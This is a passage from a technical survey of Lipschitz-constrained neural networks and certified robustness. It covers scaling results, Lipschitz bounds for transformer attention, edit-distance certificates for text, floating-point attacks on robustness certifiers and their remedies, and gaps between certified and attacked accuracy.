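| 2023 | LiResNet | no | 81.3 | 66.9 | – | 55.2 | 38.3 | 45.6 | 35.0 |
| 2023 | LiResNet | yes | 82.1 | 70.1 | – | 55.5 | 41.5 | – | – |
| 2023 | Recipe | no | 81.0 | 69.8 | 42.9 | 53.0 | 40.2 | – | – |
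| 2023 | Recipe | yes | 87.0 | 78.1 | 53.5 | 62.1 | 50.1 | 49.0 | 38.3 |
| 2025 | BRONet | no | 81.6 | 70.6 | 42.5 | 54.3 | 40.2 | 49.3 | 37.6 |
| 2025 | BRONet | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 54.5 | 61.6 | 49.1 | 52.3 | 40.7 |
| 2026 | LipNeXt | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 43.3 | 57.4 | 44.1 | 57.0 | 41.2 |
| 2026 | LipNeXt | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 55.8 | 63.6 | 55.2 | – | – |

LipNeXt is the latest scaling result named in the October 2026 tutorial by Brau and colleagues. On ImageNet, LipNeXt with two billion parameters has a certified accuracy only half a point higher than BRONet with 86 million. However, BRONet used generated images, and LipNeXt's clean accuracy is 4.7 points higher. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, increasing LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised certified accuracy at 36/255 from 71.2% to 73.2% but lowered it at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%.

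### What more data buys

Researchers made the extra images with diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into images resembling those in the training set. Training LiResNet with a million such images raised its certified accuracy by about three points on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) reports gains of up to 5.28 points on CIFAR-10 across four architectures and two norms. The gains were largest for networks that had done much better on training images than on test images. Generated data mostly closed that gap, whether researchers used one, five or ten million images.

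The recipe study found a larger effect. Its network reached 69.2% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 when trained only on real images, 75.4% when trained only on generated ones, and 78.1% with three generated images for every real one. Hu and colleagues suggested that generated images help because they are easier to classify, so a Lipschitz network uses less of its limited capacity on unusual images near the boundary between classes. This explanation assumes the networks underfit, whereas the explanation in *Raising the Bar* is that they overfit. Both may apply, depending on the network. The larger LipNeXt models overfitted CIFAR-10 without generated images, while the LiResNet that the recipe started from couldn't fit its training set.

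These gains came partly from data outside the original training set. The recipe study used generated images, after discarding the 20% that scored lowest on a separate classifier trained on 940 million outside images. LipNeXt used the same generated data.

In 2025, Prach and Lampert found that each doubling of the training set adds about five points of certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, according to Brau and colleagues. At that rate, going from 70% to 90% would take four doublings, from 50,000 images to 800,000. If generated images were as useful as real ones, adding a million of them to the original 50,000 would raise accuracy by about 22 points. LiResNet gained 3.2 points from a million generated images, and the recipe network gained 8.9 from its full set. Either generated images help much less than real ones, or the gain per doubling shrinks as the training set grows.

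## 2021 to 2026: Attention and transformers

The Lipschitz networks described so far consist of layers with finite Lipschitz constants. Transformers, the networks behind language models and many image classifiers, contain a layer that has none, called attention. A transformer splits its input into tokens, such as word fragments or image patches, and represents each token as a vector. Attention replaces each of these vectors with a weighted average over all the tokens. For tokens x₁, …, xₙ, it first computes a score for every pair,

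s_ij = (W_Q x_i)·(W_K x_j) / √d,

where W_Q and W_K are learned matrices and d is the number of entries in W_Q x_i. The softmax function then turns the scores of token i into positive weights that add up to 1:

P_ij = exp(s_ij) / (exp(s_i1) + … + exp(s_in)).

The new vector for token i is P_i1 W_V x₁ + … + P_in W_V xₙ, where W_V is a third learned matrix. Transformers run several of these computations, called "heads", in parallel and alternate them with ordinary layers.

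### Why the slope has no limit

Unlike a linear layer, whose weights are the same for every input, attention computes its weights from products of the inputs, so these weights can change faster when the inputs are larger. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant under any of the usual norms.

An example with three tokens, each a single number, shows this. Let the tokens be 0, 10 and −10, and let all three matrices equal 1. The first token's score with each token is the product of the two, so all three scores are 0, the weights are 1/3 each, and the output is 0. If the first token rises to 0.01, its scores become 0.0001, 0.1 and −0.1, and the weights become 0.332, 0.367 and 0.301. Its output rises to 0.67, which is 67 times the change in the token.

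With s and −s in place of 10 and −10, the slope at zero is the variance of the three tokens plus 1/3, or 2s²/3 + 1/3. The slope is 1 for s = 1, 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100. Attention is not this steep everywhere. If s = 100 and the first token is 1, almost all of the first token's attention weight falls on the token 100, so small changes to the first token barely affect its output.

If attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, multiplying the layers' constants gives no finite bound for the whole network. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, computed upper and lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant of a 50-layer convolutional network on ImageNet, which were about 40 orders of magnitude apart. For a vision transformer, they could give only lower bounds.

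### Bounds for tokens of limited size

Attention has a finite Lipschitz constant if the tokens stay within a ball. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) notes that this restriction is not significant in practice, because the set of possible inputs is finite. Most transformers also normalise each token before or after attention, which limits the size of the vectors that attention receives.

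Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, proved that if every token has length at most R, the L2 Lipschitz constant of one attention head is at most

√3 × ‖W_V‖ × √(‖A‖² R⁴ (4n + 1) + n), where A = W_KᵀW_Q/√d.

With R and both norms equal to 1, the bound is 39 for 100 tokens and 77 for 400, so it grows like √n. For larger R, the bound grows roughly as R², reaching about 3,470 for 100 tokens when R = 10. A similar formula, with n + 1 in place of 4n + 1, applies to the masked attention used in text generators, where each token's average includes only that token and earlier ones.

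The factor √n comes from tokens that attract most of the attention. If all 100 tokens in a sequence put nearly all their weight on the same token, every output is a copy of it. Moving that token by δ then moves all 100 outputs by δ each, a total L2 change of 10δ. Castin and colleagues proved that for W_V = I the constant is at least √(n − 1)/2 at any sequence length that occurs in practice, so a tighter analysis cannot remove the √n growth.

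Castin and colleagues measured local Lipschitz constants in two language models, BERT and GPT-2, on passages of up to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles. The constants mostly grew like n^(1/4), where n is the number of tokens, so a passage 16 times longer had a constant about twice as large. The constants grew faster, like √n, when the researchers constructed token vectors to make attention steep. In the pretrained GPT-2, growth on real text was sometimes faster than √n, apparently because the normalised token vectors were larger in longer passages.

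They also give a bound that doesn't depend on n:

‖W_V‖ × (1 + 3‖A‖R²) × exp(2‖A‖R²).

When both norms equal 1, the bound is about 30 for R = 1 but 1.8 billion for R = 3. Dividing the layer by this bound would make it 1-Lipschitz for sequences of every length, but on short sequences its output would barely change with its input.

A bound for one particular input can be much tighter. Luo and colleagues describe a 2025 result by Yudin and colleagues that takes the actual attention weights into account:

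‖W_V‖ × (‖P‖ + 2‖X‖² ‖A‖ × max_i ‖diag(P_i) − P_iP_iᵀ‖).

Here X is the matrix of tokens and P_i is the list of weights for token i. The last factor is zero when one token receives all the weight. For the tokens 0, 10 and −10, this bound is about 134, twice the true value of 67. The bound of Castin and colleagues for R = 10 is about 625. But a certificate needs a bound that holds throughout a ball around the input, and the weights can change within that ball.

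### Attention based on distance

Kim and colleagues replaced the product in the score with a negative squared distance:

s_ij = −‖W_Q x_i − W_K x_j‖² / √d.

The layer is Lipschitz if W_Q = W_K and the output is also multiplied by a matrix made from W_Q. In the example with tokens 0, s and −s, distant tokens now receive almost no weight. The slope at zero is 1.4 for s = 1 and falls to 1.0 for s = 10 and s = 100.

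For the L-infinity norm, the proven bound grows slightly more slowly than log n, where n is the number of tokens. With a single head, one number per token and all weights equal to 1, the bound is 11.5 for 100 tokens and 18.7 for 1,000. The steepest slopes that Kim and colleagues found by gradient ascent grew at a similar rate. For the L2 norm, the bound also contains a factor of √n.

They measured the drop in performance on a language model that predicts text one character at a time. The table gives its test loss (lower is better) after training with a fixed learning rate. In the last column, each attention layer is also divided by its L-infinity bound.

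| Layers | Dot-product attention | Distance-based | Distance-based, divided by bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.061 | 1.168 | 1.246 |
| 8 | 1.017 | 1.024 | 1.079 |
| 12 | failed to train | 1.008 | 1.060 |
| 16 | failed to train | 1.027 | 1.029 |

With enough layers, the constrained models performed almost as well as the best unconstrained one. Kim and colleagues aimed for invertible layers and stable training, and did not certify any predictions.

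### LipsFormer

LayerNorm, the usual normalisation in transformers, can be too steep, just as attention can. It subtracts the mean of a token's entries and divides by their standard deviation. This maps (0.001, −0.001) to (1, −1) and (−0.001, 0.001) to (−1, 1), which enlarges the distance between them a thousandfold. Tokens closer to zero give even larger factors. Practical versions add a small constant to the variance before taking its square root, which makes the slope finite, but it can still be very large.

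Qi, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *LipsFormer*, replaced each such part of a vision transformer.

| Standard part | Substitute | Lipschitz constant of the substitute |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm | CenterNorm, which subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation | D/(D − 1) for tokens with D entries |
| Dot-product attention | Attention that first rescales queries, keys and values to length about 1 | finite, with a bound that grows like n² |
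| Residual connection x + f(x) | x + αf(x), with α starting at a small value such as 0.1 | at most 1 + α if f has constant 1 |
| Random initial weights | The same weights divided by their spectral norm | 1 at the start of training |

If the network has M residual blocks, each with constant at most κ, and α = 1/M, the whole network's constant is at most (1 + κ/M)^M, which is less than e^κ. For κ = 1, e^κ is about 2.72 at any depth. But the proven bound for the new attention layer is much larger than 1 because it contains the factor 1/√ε, where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero when vectors are rescaled. With 49 tokens, ε = 10⁻⁶, and all weight norms and scaling factors equal to 1, the bound is about 4.9 million, so e^κ is too large to be a useful limit.

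Qi and colleagues wanted to stabilise training and controlled the weight norms only at its start. Their smallest model trained stably without the usual gradual increase in the learning rate, and it reached 83.5% clean accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 82.7% for the transformer it was based on. Putting back either LayerNorm or dot-product attention made training fail. They reported no certified accuracy.

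### Keeping the bound throughout training

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, limited the weight norms after every training step. They removed LayerNorm and replaced each residual connection with a weighted average of the input and the block's output, which has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 if the block does. They also divided the attention scores by d instead of √d. They measured the size of each token vector by the root mean square (RMS) of its entries. Two vectors with d entries and RMS 1 can have a dot product as large as d, so dividing by d keeps the score at 1 or below.

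Their methods for limiting the weights included spectral normalization and a new "spectral soft cap", which mainly shrinks the large singular values. The cap first changes each singular value σ to τ = σ − ασ³, then changes τ to τ + ατ³. With α = 0.1, a singular value of 1 falls by 2.7%, while one of 0.1 falls by only 0.0003%. They paired the cap with Muon, an optimiser whose updates have a known spectral norm, so they could choose α to cancel the largest possible growth in each step.

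The models in the table have 145 million parameters and were trained to predict the next token of internet text. For each model, the table shows the largest norm allowed for a weight matrix, the resulting Lipschitz bound for the whole network, and the share of tokens predicted correctly.

| Model | Weight norm limit | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Largest activation observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
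| Ordinary transformer | none | none | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| LipsFormer | none | 10¹³⁰ | 30.1% | 61 |
| Spectral normalization | 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| Spectral soft cap | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 |
| Spectral normalization | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |

A bound of 10 therefore reduced accuracy by almost half. Matching the ordinary transformer took four times as much training text and a bound of 10²⁶⁴, which makes the certified radius practically zero. The bound grows so quickly because larger weights allow larger activations, larger activations make attention steeper, and these effects multiply from layer to layer. The true Lipschitz constant may be far smaller. The model with the 10²⁶⁴ bound had much smaller activations than the ordinary transformer, and Newhouse and colleagues concluded that it operates far from the worst case.

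On an easier task, a three-layer model trained on Shakespeare's works reached 60% accuracy with a bound below 2. Its loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a published baseline that may not have been carefully tuned.

Newhouse and colleagues tested robustness to adversarial attacks only on a small fully connected image classifier. The classifier, which had a Lipschitz bound of 15.2, withstood larger perturbations than a network with a bound of 7,618.8 and the same clean accuracy of about 45%.

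### Certificates for text

A small Lipschitz constant gives less protection against attacks on text than on images, because an attacker can't change a word slightly and has to replace its whole vector. If the old and new vectors are perpendicular and both have RMS 1, the change has RMS 1.41. In the model with a Lipschitz bound of 10, the scores could then change by an RMS of up to 14, which is as large as the largest activation observed in that model.

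The Lipschitz condition works with any measure of distance, including one that counts edits. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. If each edit can reduce the predicted class's lead by at most 1, no two edits can change the prediction when the lead is 2.5.

*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) presented the first method for computing the Lipschitz constant of convolutional text classifiers with respect to the Levenshtein distance. As Brau and colleagues explain, the method extends this distance so that each layer's Lipschitz constant can be bounded. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained classifiers to be 1-Lipschitz in this distance, so a single pass through the network gives the number of edits that cannot change its prediction.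 On AG News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic, the certified accuracy was 38.80% for one edit and 13.93% for two.

Their method was about 10,000 times faster than earlier ones. Speed matters because the number of possible changes to a text grows quickly with the number of edits allowed. A 200-character text with a 30-symbol alphabet can be changed in roughly 12,000 ways with one edit, which a computer could check one by one, but in about 70 million ways with two.

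Edit distance doesn't measure meaning. Changing one letter turns "it is now safe" into "it is not safe", so a classifier that judges safety should change its answer. A certificate for one edit would guarantee that the answer stays the same. Tramèr and colleagues found the same problem with altered digits.

### What researchers have certified by late 2026

In October 2026, Brau and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional models. They considered Lipschitz transformers better suited to stabilising training than to certification. Researchers have tried to certify transformers, though. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) cites LipShiFT, a 2025 vision transformer designed for certification, and a separate design with 1-Lipschitz attention. Hu and colleagues left attention out of LipNeXt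 because attention's Lipschitz constant is hard to control.

Some certificates cover only part of a transformer. *WARP* (2026) corrects wrong predictions of language transformers by changing the weights of an inner layer. For each corrected example, it guarantees a margin of at least γ and certifies a radius of at least γ/(2L) around the layer's input vector, where L is the product bound for the changed layer, the output layer and the activation between them. The certificate doesn't cover the earlier layers, which compute this vector from the text, so it doesn't show which changes of wording are safe.

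Randomized smoothing gives a probabilistic robustness guarantee for any classifier, including a whole transformer. The Gaussian version covers small changes to numerical inputs such as pixels, but not edits to text.

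## 2025 to 2026: Guarantees under rounding error

A Lipschitz certificate is a theorem about real numbers. Brau and colleagues, for example, state theirs for score functions on real vectors. Computers use floating-point numbers instead, which have a fixed number of digits. The usual format for neural networks, float32, keeps 24 binary digits, and the computer rounds the results of additions and multiplications to fit.

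Rounding can make two outputs differ by a fixed amount, however close their inputs are. For example, a network that adds 1 to its input and then subtracts 1 has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in exact arithmetic. In float32, the input 2⁻²⁴ gives 0, because the sum rounds down to 1. The next larger input, 2⁻²⁴ + 2⁻⁴⁷, gives 2⁻²³, because the sum rounds up. The output moves about 17 million times as far as the input. A network running in floating point therefore has no useful Lipschitz constant, even if its layers are 1-Lipschitz in exact arithmetic. The program that computes the robustness certificate also rounds, and can return a radius that is too large.

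### Attacks on exact verifiers

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used rounding error to attack MIPVerify, a complete verifier, meaning a program that either proves a prediction robust or finds an adversarial example. They dimmed a test image until MIPVerify could barely certify it. At that brightness, the worst allowed change brings the image almost exactly to the decision boundary, and random changes of about 0.0000002 per pixel can be enough to cross it.

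Jia and Rinard tried 32 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10 on five implementations of the same convolution, which round differently. The attack succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases, 66 of them on CIFAR-10. CROWN, a verifier with looser bounds, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the dimmed ones, so its looseness provided a safety margin. They could still make CROWN certify wrongly when they designed the network themselves. They warned against claiming a slightly smaller radius than the verifier reports, because a network's designer can make the rounding error larger than any fixed allowance.

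Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, exploited rounding errors in the certificate itself. For a linear classifier with score w·x + b, the distance to the boundary is exactly |w·x + b|/‖w‖, so a radius computed from this formula has no margin for rounding error. On pairs of MNIST digits, they found adversarial examples inside the computed radius for up to 23% of unaltered test images when they measured the size of the change in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. The highest rate fell to 0.16% when they used a guaranteed upper limit on that size. Their remedy was interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit and rounds both outwards. This reduced the attack's success rate on random linear classifiers to zero.

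Randomized smoothing has the same weakness. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voracek and Hein, 2023) gives a case where the certified radius is 1.26 but the nearest known adversarial example is only 0.8 away.

### A formally verified certifier

Interval arithmetic doesn't protect against programming mistakes. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) describes a certifier written in Dafny, a language whose tools check a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification. Like a GloRo network, the certifier accepts a prediction at radius ε if the top class's score exceeds every other class's score by more than Kε, where K bounds the Lipschitz constant of the difference between the two scores. It uses exact fractions, rounds square roots up, and computes upper bounds on the spectral norms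 by Gram iteration.

Tobler and colleagues also found three flaws in the published code for GloRo networks. The most serious was in the power iteration. To avoid dividing by zero when rescaling the vector, the code divided by the vector's length plus 10⁻⁹. If a layer's weights are small, that length can be below 10⁻⁹. The rescaled vector is then too short and the estimated norm too small. For a layer with a single weight of 0.00001, the code returned about 0.0000094.

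To show the consequences, Tobler and colleagues trained an MNIST network with 98.45% accuracy and no special robustness. They shrank the weights of one layer and enlarged those of the next by the same factor, which leaves the network's predictions and true Lipschitz constant essentially unchanged. The GloRo code then computed a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an L2 radius of 1.58, but they found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified test images.

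The second flaw was in how the code handled ties. When looking for the strongest rival, it ignored every class whose score equalled the top score, instead of only the top class. If all the scores were equal, no rival remained and the code certified the prediction at any radius, although the input was exactly on the decision boundary. The third flaw was a rounding error. For weights near the smallest numbers that float32 can represent at full precision, about 10⁻³⁸, the computed Lipschitz constant was zero, so the code again certified every prediction at any radius.

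These flaws made little difference to networks trained normally for certification. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the verified certifier's certified accuracy was 0.01, 0.03 and 0.22 percentage points below the GloRo code's. The danger comes mainly from people who supply a model's weights or inputs to get a false certificate.

Computing the Lipschitz bounds with exact fractions was slow, taking 17 minutes for the MNIST network and 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 network. Each prediction then took about 8 milliseconds. The certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without biases, and its proof still assumes that the network runs in exact arithmetic.

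### False certificates from the network's own rounding

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested whether that last assumption matters. Lipschitz bounds are usually loose, which might have left enough margin to cover rounding errors, as it did for CROWN on the dimmed images. Murray searched near the decision boundaries of the same three networks for pairs of points where the verified certifier certifies one point and the network classifies the other differently, despite its lying within the first point's certified radius. He collected 30 such pairs for each network in each of three number formats and confirmed them in exact arithmetic.

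In float32, the false certificates had radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. The radii were larger in the less precise float16 format and smaller in float64. The largest float32 radius is about 70,000 times smaller than the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 0.141. With pixel values between 0 and 1, two different 8-bit images are at least 1/255 (about 0.004) apart, so no two ordinary image files could form such a pair.

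Murray also attacked the certified test images at the standard radii, using only 8-bit images, and found no false certificates. His search could have missed some, but for an honestly trained float32 network, rounding appears to make the guarantee inexact without giving an attacker a practical way to exploit it.

The results changed when Murray altered the networks' parameters to inflate the rounding error without raising the Lipschitz bound. The verified certifier still certified 9,549 MNIST images at the standard radius of 0.3, but he found adversarial examples for 24 of them. He refuted 204 certificates (2.5%) on Fashion-MNIST and 370 (7.9%) on CIFAR-10. He started from ordinary test images, and the adversarial examples were valid 8-bit images.

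This is a security problem for anyone who relies on certificates to accept a model from an untrusted source. A mathematically correct certifier with no programming errors can still issue false certificates, and whoever altered the model can find out which ones are false. Rounding in the network led to far fewer refuted certificates on MNIST than the power iteration flaw did, although that test used a larger radius. But rounding is harder to fix, because it requires a new bound rather than the few lines of code that would correct the power iteration flaw.

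### Bounding the deviation

Murray's remedy keeps the Lipschitz constant of the exact network and separately bounds how far rounding can move the outputs. In float32, one operation has a relative error of at most u = 2⁻²⁴, apart from a tiny extra error for results near zero. For a layer with n inputs, the errors in the products, sums and bias can add up to a factor of about

κ = (n + 1)u.

Let D_k bound the L2 distance between the computed and exact activations after layer k, and let r_k bound the length of the exact activations. For ReLU networks, leaving out the tiny extra error,

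D_k = (‖W_k‖ + κ‖|W_k|‖) D_{k−1} + κ‖|W_k|‖ r_{k−1} + u‖b_k‖,

r_k = ‖W_k‖ r_{k−1} + ‖b_k‖.

Here |W_k| is the weight matrix with every entry replaced by its absolute value. It appears because rounding errors can add up even when the products cancel. The first term of D_k carries forward the deviation from earlier layers, and the other two add the new rounding error. The initial values are D₀ = 0 and r₀ = ‖x‖ + ε, where r₀ bounds the norm of every input in the ball.

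The Lipschitz condition applies only to the exact network, so the proof has to switch from computed scores to exact ones and back. Let x′ be any input within ε of x, and consider the lead of the predicted class over one rival. Let E_x and E_ball bound the effect of rounding on this lead at x and anywhere in the ball. Then

computed lead at x′ ≥ exact lead at x′ − E_ball

≥ exact lead at x − Kε − E_ball

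≥ computed lead at x − E_x − Kε − E_ball.

If the last line is positive for every rival, the prediction cannot change. For example, with a lead of 0.5, K = 3 and ε = 0.141, exact arithmetic leaves 0.077 to spare. The certificate still holds if the two rounding terms total 0.01, but not if they total 0.1. The certifier also checks that no number can exceed the largest value the format allows.

The worst-case deviation grows quickly with depth. Suppose that each of eight layers has 128 inputs, no bias, ‖W‖ = 2 and ‖|W|‖ = 10, and that r₀ = 10. The deviation bound is about 0.0008 after one layer and 0.79 after eight. But the Lipschitz bound has also grown to 2⁸ = 256, so with ε = 0.141 the Lipschitz term is about 36. In this simplified case, the deviation relative to the Lipschitz term is

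8 × κ × (‖|W|‖/‖W‖) × r₀/ε,

or about 2%. Multiplying all the weights by the same number doesn't change this ratio. Longer inputs and smaller radii increase it.

### The cost in certified accuracy

Murray tested the method on six fully connected networks. HIGGS is a set of particle physics measurements, and the two EMNIST tasks contain handwritten characters in 62 and 47 classes. The table gives accuracy in percent, where "exact" ignores rounding in the network and "worst case" uses the bound above.

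| Dataset | Radius | Clean accuracy | Certified, exact | Certified, worst case | Certified, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.40 | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 89.10 | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 57.74 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 71.91 | 62.69 | 59.13 | 61.97 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 83.07 | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 |
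| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.3 | 83.59 | 71.25 | 68.33 | 70.06 |

The last column uses measurements made before deployment. The certifier runs the network on x in both float32 and float64 and measures the distance between the two sets of activations before the final layer. Adding the much smaller deviation bound for float64 to this distance gives a valid deviation bound for float32 at x. The certifier also replaces the pessimistic values of r_k with the lengths of the float64 activations, plus an allowance for movement within the ball.

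The CIFAR-10 network lost 19 percentage points under the worst-case bound, while the 62-class EMNIST network, with the same hidden layers, lost less than one. As in the simplified formula, the difference comes mainly from the ratio of input length to radius, which is 207 for CIFAR-10 and 35 for EMNIST. On average, the rounding terms were 1.09 times the Lipschitz term for CIFAR-10 and 0.08 times the Lipschitz term for EMNIST.

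The method rejected every false certificate from the earlier searches and certified nothing on the altered networks at the standard radii, so a user who received one of these networks would see its certified accuracy fall to zero. All six unaltered networks kept every certificate in float64 but lost them all in float16.

Murray also made the bounds much faster to compute by running Gram iteration in float64 and adding a proven allowance for its rounding error. Computing the bounds for the CIFAR-10 network took 19.5 seconds instead of many hours. Certifying one input then took between 2 and 16 milliseconds on a laptop.

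GPUPoly, an older verifier, also accounts for rounding, but it bounds each neuron separately and adds an allowance to each product. On CIFAR-10, its certified accuracy fell from 41.26% in exact arithmetic to 3.00% in float32, while Murray's fell from 35.95% to 27.52%. The test conditions favoured GPUPoly, because it had to certify a smaller set of changes and the version tested underestimated float32 rounding.

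Murray checked the theory with a proof assistant, but not the Python program that applies it. His experiments don't include convolutional networks or any network close to the size of LipNeXt. He expects the theory to cover convolutions if their spectral norms have sound bounds. He expects residual connections to need an extra error term. Low-precision formats are harder to cover because the bound becomes useless once nu reaches 1, which happens in float16 at 2,048 inputs per layer.

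The guarantee also depends on how the deployed software rounds. Murray found that TensorFlow replaces extremely small float32 numbers with zero, which his main theorem doesn't allow, so he ran the networks with other software and worked out a separate correction. He cites a 2025 study by Szász and colleagues, who built networks with hidden behaviour that appears only under a particular order of summation or numerical precision. A certificate for one implementation may therefore not hold for another, even with the same weights.

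## The state in 2026: certified accuracy against attacked accuracy

For any network and radius, true robust accuracy lies between certified robust accuracy and attacked accuracy, both of which researchers can measure. Certified robust accuracy is a lower bound (rounding errors aside) because each certificate is a proof, and attacked accuracy is an upper bound because each successful attack is a counterexample.

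The next table gives certified and attacked accuracy for two networks on CIFAR-10. SLL X-Large, a large network of SLL layers, has 73.3% clean accuracy. The recipe network, the enlarged LiResNet trained partly on generated images, has 87.0%. Hu and colleagues attacked both networks with AutoAttack.

| Network | L2 radius | Certified | Attacked | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLL X-Large | 36/255 | 64.8% | 70.3% | 5.5 |
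| SLL X-Large | 72/255 | 55.7% | 65.4% | 9.7 |
| SLL X-Large | 108/255 | 47.1% | 60.2% | 13.1 |
| Recipe | 36/255 | 78.1% | 82.3% | 4.2 |
| Recipe | 108/255 | 53.5% | 69.6% | 16.1 |

The gap between certified and attacked accuracy grows with the radius. SLL X-Large has a certified accuracy of about 65% at a radius of 36/255 and about the same attacked accuracy at 72/255, twice the radius. *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*, which introduced SLL, reports similar gaps at these radii and a gap of up to 21.7 points at a radius of 1.

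Hu and colleagues point out that their network's certified accuracy is higher than the attacked accuracy of earlier networks. Against SLL X-Large, this is true at 36/255 (78.1% compared with 70.3%) but not at 108/255 (53.5% compared with 60.2%). The two measures can also rank designs differently. In *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks*, CPL networks had slightly lower certified accuracy than SOC networks on CIFAR-100 but did better under a ten-step gradient attack. The paper suggests that its networks' certificates are too cautious because the effective Lipschitz constant is smaller than the theoretical one.

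Certified and attacked accuracy can be compared meaningfully only if they come from the same trained network. For the Sandwich layer on CIFAR-100, the published attack results come from a network with 57.5% clean accuracy and the certified results from one with 46.3%, so the difference between them means little. For LipNeXt, Hu and colleagues report only clean and certified accuracy. True robust accuracy is at least the certified accuracy and at most the clean accuracy, so for their best CIFAR-10 network it lies between 81.7% and 92.7% at radius 36/255, and between 55.8% and 92.7% at 108/255.

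Certified accuracy can be lower than attacked accuracy for four reasons. The product bound can exceed the true Lipschitz constant, and the true constant can exceed the slope near a particular image. A certificate can miss safe inputs even when the constant is exact. An attack can also miss adversarial examples.

### The product bound and the steepest slope

Khromov and Singh studied networks trained without controlling the Lipschitz constant. They used the product bound as the upper bound and the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian at any sampled image as the lower bound. The gap of about 40 orders of magnitude mentioned earlier was for a ResNet-50, with the lower bound measured on 200,000 ImageNet images. The product bound was already about 10²⁷ before training, a size that fifty factors of only 3.5 are enough to produce.

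The true constant could be anywhere between these bounds. To test whether the lower bound was far too low, Khromov and Singh searched for inputs with steeper slopes in a smaller network, ResNet-18. They took the 1,000 ImageNet images with the steepest slopes and measured the slope at a million weighted averages of them. The slopes at these averages were typically higher than at ordinary images, but by less than a factor of two. In other networks, adversarially altered images and unfamiliar inputs also raised the lower bound only slightly. They concluded that the lower bound is much closer to the slopes that matter for real data than the product bound is.

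A network with only two inputs could be checked more thoroughly, by sampling a million points across the whole input square. It was trained on data from three overlapping classes and learned to label every training point correctly. The steepest slope was 135.8 at the training points and 144.2 among the sampled points, while the product bound was 389.1. The function changed fastest at the decision boundary, which ran close to the training points, so the steepest slope at a training point was nearly as high as the steepest in the sample.

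A million points cover almost nothing of an input space with 150,528 dimensions, though they could cover a square of side 10 at a spacing of about 0.01. All weighted averages of 1,000 images lie in a flat set of at most 999 dimensions, so the ResNet-18 test left out nearly every direction in which an attacker could move. Narrow, steep ramps like those Goodfellow used against CLEVER could also lie between the samples. Khromov and Singh estimated that even measuring the slope of ResNet-50 only at the ImageNet training images would take almost as much computation as training the network.

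Measured values also depend on how researchers sample. For a small MNIST network, *Lipschitz Bound Analysis of Neural Networks* (Bose, 2022) reports a product bound of 2,042, a tighter upper bound of 801 and a measured value of 18.9. The measured value is the largest ratio of output change to input change between pairs of test images, though Bose treats it as the actual Lipschitz constant. Each ratio averages the slope along the line between two images, so it can hide a short steep stretch. Khromov and Singh found that comparing pairs gives worse estimates than computing Jacobians.

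For networks with random weights, mathematicians can prove bounds on the Lipschitz constant instead of estimating it by sampling. In *Upper and Lower Bounds for the Lipschitz Constant of Random Neural Networks*, Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues (2023) studied ReLU networks with d inputs, one output and N units per hidden layer. For networks with one hidden layer and a standard scaling of the weights, they proved that the Lipschitz constant very likely lies between √d/(4√2) and a fixed multiple of √d, whatever the width. The product bound is about √2 × (√N + √d), so it grows with the width. With 3,072 inputs and 100,000 hidden units, the product bound is about 526, while the slope at a typical input is about √3072, or 55.

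Wide networks of any fixed depth behave similarly, apart from a factor that grows logarithmically with width. The slope at a single input is also of order √d. In these random networks, the steepest slope anywhere is therefore not much larger than the slope at a typical input, and most of the slack is in the product bound.

Training makes networks much steeper. In a fully connected network with 256 units per hidden layer, Khromov and Singh found that the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant grew 63-fold and the product bound 66-fold. With 65,536 units, the lower bound grew 40-fold and the product bound tenfold. They also found that in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-100, both bounds rose with width until the networks were just large enough to fit the training data, and then fell. Larger networks can therefore become smoother without any Lipschitz penalty, although the product bound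 remains far too large to certify this.

### The slack in networks built for certification

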